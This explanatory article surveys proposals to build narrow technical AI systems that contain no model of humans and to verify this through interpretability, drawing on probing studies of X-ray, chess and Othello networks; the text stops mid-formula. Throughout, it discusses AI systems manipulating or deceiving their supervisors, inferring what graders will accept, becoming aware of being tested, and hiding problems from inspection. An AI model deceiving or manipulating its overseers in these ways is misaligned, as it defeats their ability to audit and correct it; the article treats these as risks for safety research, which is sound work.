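# Verifying that narrow AI systems do not model or reason about humans

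## What is being proposed, and why check for models of humans?

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building powerful AI systems that work only on technical problems and have no knowledge of people, then inspecting each system's internals to confirm that this knowledge is absent. To deceive or manipulate someone, a system needs some grasp of what that person believes, wants or is likely to overlook. A system without that grasp could still make mistakes, and people could still misuse it, but it would be far less able to trick the people who run it.

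A *narrow system* is an AI system built and trained for one technical domain, such as protein structure, theorem proving or chess. A *human model* is information inside an AI system about what people believe, want, know or will do, in a form the system can use.

MatterGen, a program that designs inorganic crystals, is about as clear an example of a narrow system as exists. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues trained it on 607,683 stable crystal structures, each described by its chemical elements, the positions of its atoms, and the shape of its repeating lattice (*A generative model for inorganic materials design*, 2025). During training, a fixed procedure scrambled these structures step by step, and the program learned to undo this. To generate a new crystal, it applies the same unscrambling to a random arrangement. Of the crystals it produced, 61% were missing from the team's reference databases.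 The team checked 1,024 crystals with quantum-mechanical calculations, and 75% met its criterion for stability. The team also made one in the laboratory, and the measured value of the property it had aimed for was within 20% of the target.

MatterGen's training data contain no words and no record of anyone's behaviour, and its task has essentially nothing to do with people. There is a partial exception. Zeni and colleagues tuned one version to propose magnets with a low supply-chain risk, and a score for that risk reflects how human industry is organised. The score therefore carries information about people, but this is far from a model of what any of them thinks or wants.

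*Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) surveys the active field that MatterGen belongs to. The safety proposals concern future systems that might be as narrow as MatterGen but capable enough to take over large parts of scientific research. There is little concern that MatterGen itself will manipulate its users, but it is unclear whether developers could be confident that a more capable system still contained no model of humans.

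### Networks, activations and interpretability

A neural network is a long calculation that uses adjustable numbers called *weights*. The input, such as a crystal, a chess position or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. The network multiplies these by weights, adds the results, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. It repeats this through many layers, and the last layer gives the output.

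Training sets the network's weights. The network processes an example, a formula measures how far the output is from the desired one, and a procedure adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many adjustments, the network performs the task well. Developers don't choose the individual weights or write down what the network should know. If information about people helps reduce the error, training may encode it in the weights without the developers intending it.

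*Activations* are the numbers a network computes while it processes a particular input. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. An inspector can therefore examine the weights for what the network is able to represent, and the activations for what it is representing on a given input. A system's weights might contain a model of humans that is rarely active.

*Interpretability* refers to methods for finding out what a network represents and computes by examining its internals. One common tool is the *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from the network's activations. To build a probe for the property "this passage mentions a person", a researcher collects passages that do and passages that do not, records the activations for each, and trains the classifier to tell them apart. If the probe also succeeds on new passages, the network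 *encodes* the property, though the property may not affect its output. To show that the network *uses* the property, the researcher has to remove or change the property inside the network and see whether the output changes.

### From the behaviorist genie to STEM AI

The earliest of the three main proposals comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It appears in *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas. A genie, in a usage that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for a user. A behaviorist genie may understand materials and machines extremely well, but it models minds only within a class of models that its builders have approved in advance. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner and to the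 period when psychologists thought it disreputable to discuss what goes on inside a mind. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists behaviorist genies alongside oracles, which only answer questions, and systems whose algorithms their builders mostly know.

The restriction covers all minds, including AI minds. Arbital lists four dangers that seem to depend on modelling minds well: deceiving or manipulating the programmers, recursive self-improvement, creating simulated people who could suffer, and reasoning about distant hostile superintelligences. The entry sketches two ways to build such an AI. In one, the AI may rewrite its own code, and it detects when a problem may become a problem about minds and routes it to one of the approved models. In the other, the AI does not improve itself, and its builders know its algorithm and have limited its capabilities by hand.

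The first design needs a way to reliably detect whenever the AI tries to model a human, including when it models something humans have partly affected, such as most of the Earth's surface. Human monitors could instead approve each new subject as it comes up, but they would have to be constantly vigilant, particularly if the AI tried to start a new line of human modelling every second.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose own proposals put human judgement at the centre of training, left a sceptical comment under Arbital's entry. He would find it shocking if people accepted so large a loss of usefulness for safety. He also doubted that the restriction would help much, because he found it hard to imagine an AI that its builders could more or less control and that became dangerous only when it started to think about people. He thought such a flaw would point to something deeply wrong,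 which would probably cause trouble in some other way. This is a good objection to relying on the restriction alone, but a weaker one to using it as one safeguard among several, and the entry itself describes most of the control problem as still unsolved under the restriction.

In early 2019, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant turned the idea from a design into a research agenda with their post *Thoughts on Human Models*. Kumar was a research scientist at DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at MIRI. They observed that safety research was mostly moving towards human models. Because it is hard to write down what people want, the leading proposals had AI systems learn it from people's approval, choices or behaviour, which deliberately builds a human model into the system. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more practical work on systems without human models.

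One of their reasons is that human judgement is a better check on a system's output when the system has not learned how humans judge. Another concerns bugs. If the builders work out a safe design but implement it slightly wrong, they get a similar design instead, so all the similar designs need to be safe too. If the system contains a good psychological model of its users, some of those designs are very bad, because the system could use the model to infer what mistakes the users will make and which loopholes they will miss. A bug could also reverse the sign of the objective, which would be worse if the objective encoded human preferences than if it concerned abstract puzzles.

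Kumar and Garrabrant did not regard their arguments as decisive, but they thought developers should settle early whether modelling humans is a good idea, because it should be done either very well or not at all. Their post relies on choices made before a system is built, such as training an AI in a computer-generated virtual world instead of on human text and video. It contains no plan for inspecting a finished system.

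The following year, Evan Hubinger, then also a research fellow at MIRI, described a scheme that included inspection in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He named it STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model purely on abstract science, engineering or mathematics problems, then use "transparency tools", his term for interpretability, to ensure that it is not thinking about anything outside its sandbox. He expects that an AI without complex models of human behaviour would be much less able to trick people.

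The inspection is a necessary part of this scheme. Hubinger thinks it likely that, in the limit of training, the best-performing STEM systems would have goals that put them in conflict with people, since resources and freedom from interruption help with almost any goal. Clean training data alone do not remove that worry. The hope is that developers can keep the model from ever considering anything outside the sandbox, and so prevent it from becoming such a system. In discussing another of the eleven proposals, Hubinger cites the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who calls such checks a "mulligan", the golfing term for a second shot without penalty, because developers can discard a model that looks wrong and start over.

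Hubinger adds a reason for leaving humans out that is unrelated to trickery. He suggests that modelling an agent such as a human makes a system more likely to become an agent itself, so excluding humans may make it easier to keep the system from forming its own goals. He does not think the sandbox condition is enough, partly because a model that meets it could still build another model that does not.

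STEM AI also sets a broader restriction. Yudkowsky's genie may reason about anything except minds, and Kumar and Garrabrant want to keep out information about people. Hubinger's condition excludes all *outside-world cognition*, meaning any computation about things beyond the assigned problem, such as the system's hardware, its training or its supervisors. A system that represented itself as a program on a server with an off switch would fail his test even if it had no model of human psychology. Applying this condition requires deciding where the assigned problem ends, which is easy for chess but much harder for medicine.

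### Why look for the topic and not the intention

Garrabrant would not check for manipulation directly, even though manipulation is the harm that people fear and such a check would leave harmless thoughts about people alone. He explained why in a February 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is an edited transcript of that conversation.

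In 2019 Garrabrant and Kumar had written that human modelling lies very close to manipulation in the space of possible designs. Two years later he had a clearer idea of what "close" should mean. He did not chiefly mean that a system doing the one is apt to slip into the other, although he believed that too. He meant that someone observing the system's internals would struggle to tell the two apart. Spelled out, with some steps that the conversation leaves implicit, the argument goes like this:

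1. Manipulating people requires reasoning about people. A system that hides something from its supervisors, or talks them into something, has to represent in some form what they will notice and how they will react.
2. Supervisors cannot count on spotting manipulation from the output, because successful manipulation looks fine to the people it works on. They have to look inside.
3. With a great deal of work (Garrabrant mentioned twenty years) interpretability may become able to distinguish a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about humans, even if the physics is far beyond the people watching.
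4. Interpretability will probably not become able to distinguish a system that is manipulating people from one that is honestly trying to serve them. Garrabrant saw "no hope" of this.
5. Where a task does not require thinking about people, supervisors should therefore draw the line around all thought about people, and treat any of it as a reason to stop.

The fourth premise is the least obvious. A tutoring program might pick one explanation over another because it predicts that a particular student will find it convincing. Whether the program is teaching or misleading the student depends on whether the explanation is true and on the purpose of the choice. The program makes the same prediction about the student in either case, and that prediction is the part an inspector is most likely to find. A calculation of crystal energies, by contrast, need not have anything in common with such a prediction.

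The difficulty of drawing the line therefore depends on whether harmless modelling of humans is allowed. As Garrabrant put it later in the conversation, physics is easy to separate from manipulation if innocent modelling of humans is also forbidden. The line is much harder to draw if innocent modelling has to be permitted along with physics. The rule forbids a lot of legitimate thought in return for a boundary that someone might be able to enforce.

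Garrabrant presented premises 3 and 4 as forecasts about interpretability, without experiments. In Bensinger's transcript, Shah is much more optimistic about supervision, though he agrees that it gets harder when a system's proper job is close to manipulation. The argument assumes that interpretability tools will be good enough to identify the subject of a system's thoughts, since otherwise no one could enforce the ban, but not good enough to read its purposes, since then there would be no need to forbid honest thought about people. Garrabrant gave a moderate probability that systems without human models would be significantly easier to align, and a small but not negligible probability that they would be enough to "save the world".

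Kumar and Garrabrant give three other reasons to avoid human models, which would hold even if manipulation were not a concern. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and mistreating it would be what Bostrom calls "mind crime". A system that predicts goal-directed creatures may develop goal-directed parts of its own, although Kumar and Garrabrant think modelling humans raises this risk only slightly. And a system that accurately encodes what people value, and cares about it, gives third parties something to threaten.

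### Later versions

Yudkowsky has returned to the idea several times. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, he mentioned that he was drafting a list of principles, for a work of fiction, for an AI that carries out one bounded task without destroying the world. The list appears in *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. "Behaviorism" means that the AI does not model other minds in predictively accurate detail, and "Domaining" means that it works out only what it needs to know for its task. "Whitelisting" means that every boundary in the system should specify what is allowed rather than what is forbidden, which is closer to Hubinger's sandbox than to a list of banned subjects.

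Yudkowsky's policy writing also includes a version of the idea. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* calls for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs. He might allow one exception, for AIs that are trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, and that stop short of the level where they start talking or planning.

MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) describes how someone might train such a system. A weak AI would read medical papers and write out only the medical facts in a special-purpose language, and developers would then train a second AI on the result. The second AI would not train on the papers themselves, because they mention a larger world and carry information about the humans who wrote them. Its training data would also exclude psychology, programming and game theory.

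The developers would also have to halt at the first warning sign. MIRI contrasts this with what it considers normal practice, in which developers try one patch after another until the sign disappears, which favours systems whose problems are hidden. The same problem applies to inspecting for models of humans. A developer who finds one and, instead of halting, retrains the system until the probe no longer detects it cannot assume that the model is gone.

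MIRI does not recommend the project. It holds that medical facts depend on the rest of the world, so a system that keeps getting better at medicine must eventually start to infer facts outside medicine, including facts about people. It also says it would trust at most about ten people to run such an effort, and it would rather see frontier development shut down. But it does not call the approach impossible, which leaves open whether anyone can establish that a system has no model of humans, or at least is not using one. If someone can, it is also unclear whether the absence reduces the risk of manipulation enough to justify the lost capabilities.

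## What counts as modelling or reasoning about a human?

An inspector who reports that a system has no human model could mean several different things. A network can contain information about people that it ignores, or rely on a fact about people without working anything out about them. A system with no such information today could also pick some up tomorrow. There are at least five properties whose absence the inspector might be claiming:

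- (a) *Dependence*: something in the system, such as its weights, activations or outputs, has a statistical relationship with a fact about people.
- (b) *Encoding*: a probe can read that fact from the activations, whether or not the network uses it.
- (c) *Use*: the fact affects the output, so removing or changing it inside the network changes what the network produces.
- (d) *Reasoning*: the system works out what a person believes, wants or will do in order to choose its output.
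- (e) *Acquisition*: the system has the capacity to gain any of the other properties later.

Reasoning about a person involves using information about them, and that information, if accurate, depends statistically on the person. Acquisition differs from the other four because an untrained network has it in full and has none of the others.

The first three properties roughly match distinctions that Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) drew in *Use and usability* after reviewing how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. Some researchers count any internal state that carries information as a representation, others require the information to be useful or in a usable format, and others require the system to actually use it. Baker and colleagues don't rank these definitions, because they serve different projects. For human models too, the property that matters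 depends on the danger one has in mind.

### Why dependence is too strict a test

Statistical dependence has an exact measure, called *mutual information*. Let N be something an inspector can record from the system on each input, such as one activation, and let H be a fact about the people connected with that input. Their mutual information, in bits, is

I(N;H) = Σ p(n,h) log₂ [ p(n,h) / (p(n) p(h)) ]

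Here p(n,h) is the probability that N takes the value n while H takes the value h, p(n) and p(h) are the probabilities of each value alone, and the sum runs over all pairs of values. The total is the average amount by which learning N reduces uncertainty about H. It is zero if N and H are independent, because p(n,h) then equals p(n)p(h) and every logarithm is zero. Otherwise it is positive. For example, if half of a hospital's patients are women, and an activation is high for 90% of women and low for 90% of men, the activation carries about 0.53 bits of information about a patient's sex, out of the 1 bit needed to determine it.

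Dependence requires only that the mutual information I(N;H) be greater than zero. Weights don't vary from input to input, so for them the test is whether training would have produced different weights if the people behind the data had been different.

Nearly any real system contains some information about humans. MatterGen learned from crystals, not text, but chemists chose which materials to study, and their choices presumably reflect what somebody wanted to build. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even an abstract puzzle contains information about its designer, especially if the designer tuned it to stand in for a more human problem. But a system can carry information about something without modelling it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age. Similarly, a person's heart rate carries information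 about how excited they are, but neither the trunk nor the heart models anything. Requiring a system to contain no information about humans is therefore too strict a test, and would leave developers almost nothing to build.

In his 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant said that he hoped to check for something like mutual information, but that he was not proposing mutual information itself as the criterion. A member of the audience suggested counting only the dependence that remains given physics and other background facts W, written I(N;H | W). A program would then not count as modelling humans if its crystals matched what engineers want only because both depend on which crystals are stable. Garrabrant suspected that the right concept did not exist yet, and provisionally called it "logical mutual information".

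Shah thought that people who treat human modelling as a yes-or-no matter say too many wrong things, and he proposed a scale from 0 to 10. A system needs some information about what people want to do anything they like. On his account, a system's place on the scale depends mostly on its task, with physics low and marketing high. During the conversation, he came to accept that *process feedback*, training a system on people's judgements of how it reached an answer, also adds information about people. It might multiply the amount tenfold in a physics system (he made up the number) and add about 1% in a marketing system.

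A scale fits the facts better, but bits would be a poor unit for it, because one bit about which of two laboratories first made a crystal would count the same as one bit about whether the supervisor reads the logs. Garrabrant made the related point that process feedback might bring a system closer to manipulation even where it adds little mutual information.

### Encoding and use in chest X-rays

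The clearest evidence that a technical system can encode information without using it comes from radiology. Radiologists widely assumed that a chest X-ray does not reveal a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks that could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. So developers can be wrong about which facts their data contain, even when experts have examined the data.

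Gichoya and colleagues worried that networks for detecting disease would encode race and that this would influence their diagnoses. But a network can encode information without using it, as Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explained with coloured shapes in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. Suppose each shape comes with two measurements, x₁ and x₂. If colour depends only on x₁ and shape only on x₂, a network that sorts by colour can discard x₂, and the shape is lost. If colour and shape always go together, sorting by one also sorts by the other. If colour depends on x₁ + x₂ and shape on x₁ − x₂, a network that sorts by colour needs both measurements, and a probe can work out the shape from them even though the network doesn't use shape to reach its answer.

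Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured encoding and use side by side. They took 230,697 X-rays of 60,518 patients at a Boston hospital, and six image networks that had not seen these X-rays in training. They studied 24 attributes of the patients, including sex, race and various illnesses, and ten findings that a radiologist might report, such as an enlarged heart. For each combination, the procedure went as follows:

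1. Run the X-rays through the network with its weights fixed, and record the activations of the last layer, X.
2. Train a linear probe to read the attribute from X. Its AUROC measures encoding.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the finding from X, and record its AUROC.
4. Use linear regression to estimate the part of X that the attribute predicts, and subtract it, which leaves X̃. For sex, this roughly means shifting the activations so that men and women have the same average.
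5. Train a new classifier to predict the finding from X̃. The fall, AUROC(X) − AUROC(X̃), measures how much the prediction depended on the attribute.

| Attribute | AUROC of the probe | Average fall in AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three attributes for a probe to read, but it mattered most to the predictions. An inspector who ranked the attributes by how well a probe could read them would have reversed their order of importance. How strongly an attribute was associated with a finding in the patient records was a much better guide, and explained about half of the variation in the falls.

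After the removal, a small nonlinear network could still read sex from X̃ with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with an AUROC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues also tried a nonlinear removal on five attributes, and sex and race again came last, but some trace of them remained. They therefore claim only to have measured linear use. Step 5 limits the result further, because the new classifier can compensate by using other information that correlates with the attribute. The fall therefore shows how much the prediction needed the attribute, which may well be less than how much the original classifier used it.

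A system can also treat groups of people differently without using the fact that distinguishes them. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a network called CheXzero underdiagnosed female, younger and Black patients, and suggested that its strong encoding of demographic information might explain this. When Kim and colleagues tested CheXzero, removing race lowered accuracy by only 0.0013, while accuracy differed by 0.059 between racial groups. In their six main networks, removing race reduced the average gap only from 0.071 to 0.070.

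Sex, race and heart failure are not beliefs or intentions, so none of these networks had a human model in the sense used here. The methodological lesson still applies to other kinds of network. Elazar and colleagues introduced the remove-and-retest approach for language models in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). Networks can encode properties that their task does not require, which *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) calls incidental encoding. A careful test also needs the controls set out in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). Removing the property should hurt performance more than removing the same amount of random information, and putting it back should restore most of the lost performance.

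More recent experiments have found mismatches in both directions between what a probe can read and what affects a network's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes networks that count the objects in a picture. In the middle layers, replacing the objects' activations with those from another picture changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the objects' activations, but replacing them no longer changed the answer. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the activations of Google's language model Gemma 2 into separate features and compared those used by a truth-detecting probe with those that drove the model's output. The two sets overlapped by about 12%. Removing features from the overlap flipped the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for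 features that only the probe used and 1% for random ones.

A network can therefore use information that a given probe misses, which is one reason a failed probe does not prove that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a linear probe tests only whether a linear classifier can recover the information. Whether a network "encodes" something always depends on the method used to read it. A more powerful method will find more, but it also does more of the computation itself, so its success is weaker evidence about the network.

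### From use to reasoning

Many ordinary programs use facts about people. A program that adds trains at eight in the morning uses a fact about what people do, but it may have stored only a regularity. It would be reasoning about people if it predicted which commuters will abandon a slow line once they hear of a faster one, compared several timetables by how those commuters would respond, and picked one on that basis. Manipulation has the same structure, because the system predicts a person's reaction and uses that prediction to choose an output.

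*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Harding's criteria, under which an internal state is a representation if it carries information, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can misrepresent. The last criterion suggests a test for reasoning, in which an inspector could alter the network's internal estimate of what a person believes. If the system reasons about that person, its new output should suit someone who held the altered belief. If the output only gets worse, the network probably used the information in a cruder way. Harding also ties representation to a particular task, so a network that ignores its information about people when proving theorems might still use it for another task.

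Hubinger gives a reason to think that reasoning about people differs in kind from storing facts about them. If a system can identify the best action for an agent in a given situation, it probably has to search for good actions itself, even if its developers wanted only predictions. The two are still hard to distinguish in practice, because a large enough store of regularities about how people respond will look like reasoning in familiar situations. An inspector may have to construct unfamiliar ones to tell the difference.

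### Four hard cases

A theorem prover trained on published proofs might come to prefer lemmas that mathematicians find elegant. This preference guides its search and reflects what people want, so strictly speaking the prover has a human model. But if elegant lemmas also make later proofs shorter, a prover that had never seen human work might develop the same preference, which would then be as much information about mathematics as about mathematicians. (Representations of player skill in a chess network trained on human games raise a similar question.) Any part of the preference that doesn't help with proofs, such as fashions in notation, is information about people but is of little use for deceiving them. The prover would become worrying if it started to predict which steps a referee would accept without checking.

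Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. The AI can hardly avoid using information about people's behaviour, such as how many will travel between two districts at a given hour. But the passengers matter less here than the engineers who review the design. Kumar and Garrabrant fear that a bad design that looks good may be easier to produce than a good one, and an AI with a model of the reviewers could end up producing the bad one. Passenger counts would do very little to help it make a bad design look good, but a model of what makes a station feel safe would help more, because it also applies to reviewers. An *absence claim*, the claim that a network contains no human model of a stated kind, therefore has to specify whose minds it covers.

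A drug model that predicts how a compound affects the liver represents human bodies in detail but not minds, so, like the X-ray networks, it has no human model. That could change if developers ask it to predict the results of clinical trials, because patients report their own pain, respond to placebos and stop taking pills that make them feel sick. Learning about people's expectations and choices could help the model predict all this accurately.

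The last case is a puzzle solver. A person working on a composed chess problem may reason that the composer would not have put a bishop on the board without a purpose. A program could learn this as a regularity (every piece matters), which would count as use. It could also work out what the composer had in mind, which would be reasoning in the full sense, even in a domain that seems to have nothing to do with people. Tests of inputs and outputs alone could easily miss the difference, since both programs would solve the puzzle. This is the most troubling of the four cases because the people who set training problems often also judge the answers, and a program that infers what the setter intended has most of what it needs to infer what the grader will accept.

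### Human models and other outside-world cognition

Hubinger's sandbox condition also covers thoughts that involve no person, some of which can lead to reasoning about people. A system that notices its inputs arriving in a different format on some days has no human model, but it may be developing *evaluation awareness*, the recognition that it is being tested, and a test implies that someone is running it. Conversely, the transit system could model passengers without thinking about anything outside its assigned problem. A check for human models can therefore pass a system that a check for outside-world cognition would fail, and vice versa.

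The Arbital entry also proposes keeping the AI from modelling alien civilisations. This might be comparatively easy because no aliens are visible, so leaving them out shouldn't disrupt the rest of the AI's model of the world, whereas leaving out humans would.

Reasoning about agents in general is harder to classify. Decision theory does not refer to humans, but an audience member suggested to Garrabrant and Shah that a system that understood agents in the abstract might attack whoever was running it without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant found reasoning about agents less scary than reasoning about humans, but still scary. Shah said that anyone trying to exclude the kinds of reasoning that a betrayal requires should probably exclude reasoning about agents in general too.

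### What each safety purpose requires

The dangers that Kumar, Garrabrant and Yudkowsky list do not all depend on the same property.

| Purpose | What has to be absent |
|---|---|
| Independent audits | Dependence on the auditors' judgement, beyond what the quality of the output explains |
| Less damage from bugs | Encoding of what people value or overlook |
| No planned manipulation | Reasoning about the people who use or supervise the system |
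| Nothing for third parties to threaten | Use of people's values as the system's own goal |
| No mind crime | Reasoning that simulates a person in great detail |
| No unexpected agents | Reasoning that predicts people by reproducing their planning |
| Thoughts that supervisors can classify | Use of, or reasoning with, information about people during the task |

Audits have the strictest requirement. Kumar and Garrabrant describe the problem as mutual information between the system's outputs and the auditors' judgement. Requiring none at all would be too strict, because competent auditors should approve good designs. An audit loses its value when outputs and verdicts remain dependent among designs of equal quality, or I(output; verdict | quality) > 0. This can happen even if the network encodes nothing about the auditors. If developers reject a flawed design, adjust the program and try again,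 they gradually select for designs whose flaws they fail to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure from a system that models its auditors, but an inspector looking for a human model inside the network would not detect it.

If the concern is bugs, even information the system doesn't use matters, because a mistake in the program could connect it to the output. A removal test that finds the information is not used today therefore gives only limited assurance. If the concern is threats, however, a system can store people's values without creating the risk, because a blackmailer gains nothing by threatening values the system does not pursue.

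Planned manipulation requires reasoning about the person being manipulated, but an output can mislead people without any plan if training happened to reward what people liked. Mind crime depends on the computation itself, so it could occur even when the system discards the answer. Arbital's entry therefore proposes a "nonperson predicate", a test that certifies computations as not being people. The test would have to resist loopholes while still passing enough harmless computations for the AI to function.

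A claim that a system has no human model describes the system only as it was when someone inspected it, so whether the system could acquire one later matters for every row of the table. A crystal generator with fixed weights and no memory between runs has little capacity to do so, while a research system that collects its own data and trains other programs has a great deal.

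## Do systems trained on technical data form models of people?

Researchers can compare strong chess networks trained on games between people with ones trained only by playing against themselves. Both kinds play by the same rules, which contain no psychology, so anything a network has learned about people probably came from its training games.

### A chess network that estimates its players' skill

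Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. One model had 25 million weights in 8 layers, and the other had 50 million in 16 layers. Each game was a line of text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", written with a vocabulary of 32 characters, and the models learned only to predict the next character. Karvonen gave them no rules, board or information about the players. The larger model still made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

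A network with this task has a reason to work out how good the players are. Let x be the game so far, m the next move, and s the skill of the player about to move. Then

P(m | x) = Σₛ P(m | x, s) P(s | x)

Strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position, so P(m | x, s) changes with s. A network can therefore predict moves better if it uses the earlier moves to estimate the player's skill, which is the factor P(s | x). But it might reach the same predictions without computing this factor separately, so Karvonen had to examine the network's internals to find out whether it does.

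Lichess records each player's Elo rating, a number that goes up with wins and down with losses. Karvonen used the ratings to train a probe:

1. Collect games in which White's rating is either below 1550 or above 2050.
2. Run each game through the network with its weights fixed. Between turns 25 and 35, record the activations after one layer, a list A of 512 numbers.
3. Fit a table of weights W that turns A into a probability for each of the two groups, P = softmax(A·W). (Softmax rescales any set of scores into probabilities that add up to 1.)
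4. Measure how often the probe is right on new games.
5. Do the same with a network of identical design whose weights are still random.

The probe identified the right group 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 69.3% of the time on the untrained network. The untrained network's activations are a scrambled copy of the text, and the text contains clues to skill that a probe can learn to detect on its own. Training the network can therefore account for only the remaining 21 percentage points.

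Karvonen first tried to predict players' exact ratings with a probe, but this was a poor test. The probe's average error was 150 points on the trained network and only 215 on an untrained one, used as a control. Most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle was usually close.

### What a probe score has to beat

An untrained network is one possible control among several. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, which is the score that simple features of the input already allow, and a ceiling, which is the best score that the full input allows. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

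U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is about 0.69 for Karvonen's probe if the floor is the untrained network's accuracy of 69.3% and the ceiling is 100%. The true ceiling is lower because a good player can have a bad game, and correcting for this would raise U. However, a classifier designed to pick out clues in the text might beat 69.3%, which would raise the floor and lower U.

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. In Othello, players place black and white discs and flip their opponent's discs by surrounding them. Researchers trained a network on lists of Othello moves, and a linear probe correctly identified whether a square was black, white or empty 74% of the time, against 46% for guessing. Garg found that a classifier that labels each disc by who placed it, ignoring every flip, gets 80%. So the probe gave no evidence that the network tracks flips. When other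 researchers tested whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, a linear probe reached 99%, well above a baseline of 81%. The network was tracking flips, but it represented discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white.

### Steering the network's estimate of skill

To test whether the network uses its skill estimate, Karvonen turned to *steering*, which means changing the activations while the network runs and observing how the output changes. In networks of this type, each layer adds its result to a running list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which later layers read. An experimenter can add something of their own:

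x′ = x + αd

Here x is the residual stream, d is the direction that represents the property, and α sets the strength of the change. Karvonen computed the direction for skill in two ways. He subtracted the probe's weights for weak players from its weights for strong players. He also computed it without a probe, by subtracting the average activations over 2,000 games by weak players from the average over 2,000 games by strong players. If α is too large, the network produces illegal moves and gibberish, so he kept only settings that left more than 98% of moves legal.

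The networks then played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest level of Stockfish, a standard chess program. In half of the conditions, each game started after 20 random moves.

| Network and start | Win rate, unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
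| 8 layers, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The falls in the last column are fairly weak evidence, because nearly any damage to a network makes it play worse. The rises, especially the one from 16.7% to 43.2%, are much harder to explain without a skill estimate that affects the moves. Karvonen proposes that the network imitates whoever seems to be playing. After 20 random moves, the game looks like beginners' play, so the network continues it as beginners would, and adding the skill direction undoes this. His probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 randomly started games as low-skill, which supports this explanation.

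The averaged direction worked better than the one from the probe, which raised the smaller network's win rate on random starts only to 24.7%.

### Is a skill estimate a model of a person?

The network's estimate of a player's skill counts as a human model by the definition used here, because it is information about what the player knows and will do, and the network uses it. But it is about as simple as a human model could be. It amounts to roughly one number, and nothing in Karvonen's experiments suggests that the network represents what a player believes about the position or is planning. In the terms of the previous section, he showed encoding and use but not reasoning.

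It isn't clear that the number describes a person. No player chose the 20 random moves, yet the probe classified them as a weak player's. The network may be estimating something like the quality of the moves in the text, which is a property of the game. In ordinary games, move quality is hard to distinguish from player skill because players tend to stay at their own level throughout. An experimenter could separate the two with games in which a grandmaster takes over from a beginner halfway through and the text announces the change. If the network raised its estimate before seeing any of the grandmaster's moves, it would have something closer to a model of the player.

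Even this limited estimate of a player's skill matters for safety. Weak players overlook things, and a system that can estimate how much its opponent overlooks has some of the information it would need to set a trap. In Karvonen's networks, the estimate is only useful for imitation, because they learned to predict games rather than win them.

How the estimate arose matters more than how rich it is. Karvonen did not train the network to produce it, and the ratings were not in the training text. The network learned it because the training data recorded people's choices, which depended on a hidden fact about those people. For the same reason, a larger network could learn more such facts if it were trained on records that reflect more of them.

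### Self-play without human games

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, starting with random weights and playing against itself. Its network takes in a position and predicts the result of the game and the best next moves. A search procedure uses these predictions to choose moves, and the network then trains on the moves the search preferred and on who won. No humans play in these games, so estimating a human player's skill would not improve the network's predictions, whereas it could for Karvonen's networks.

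McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched the network for ideas that human players use. They took many of these from the formula with which Stockfish scores a position, such as the safety of the king and the mobility of the pieces, and wrote 116 more themselves, including forks and pins. They then trained linear probes on positions from 100,000 recorded human games. Each layer has 16,384 activations, enough for a probe to find patterns by chance, so they added a penalty for every activation the probe relied on. For a concept c with a numerical score, the probe's weights w and constant b minimise

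average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

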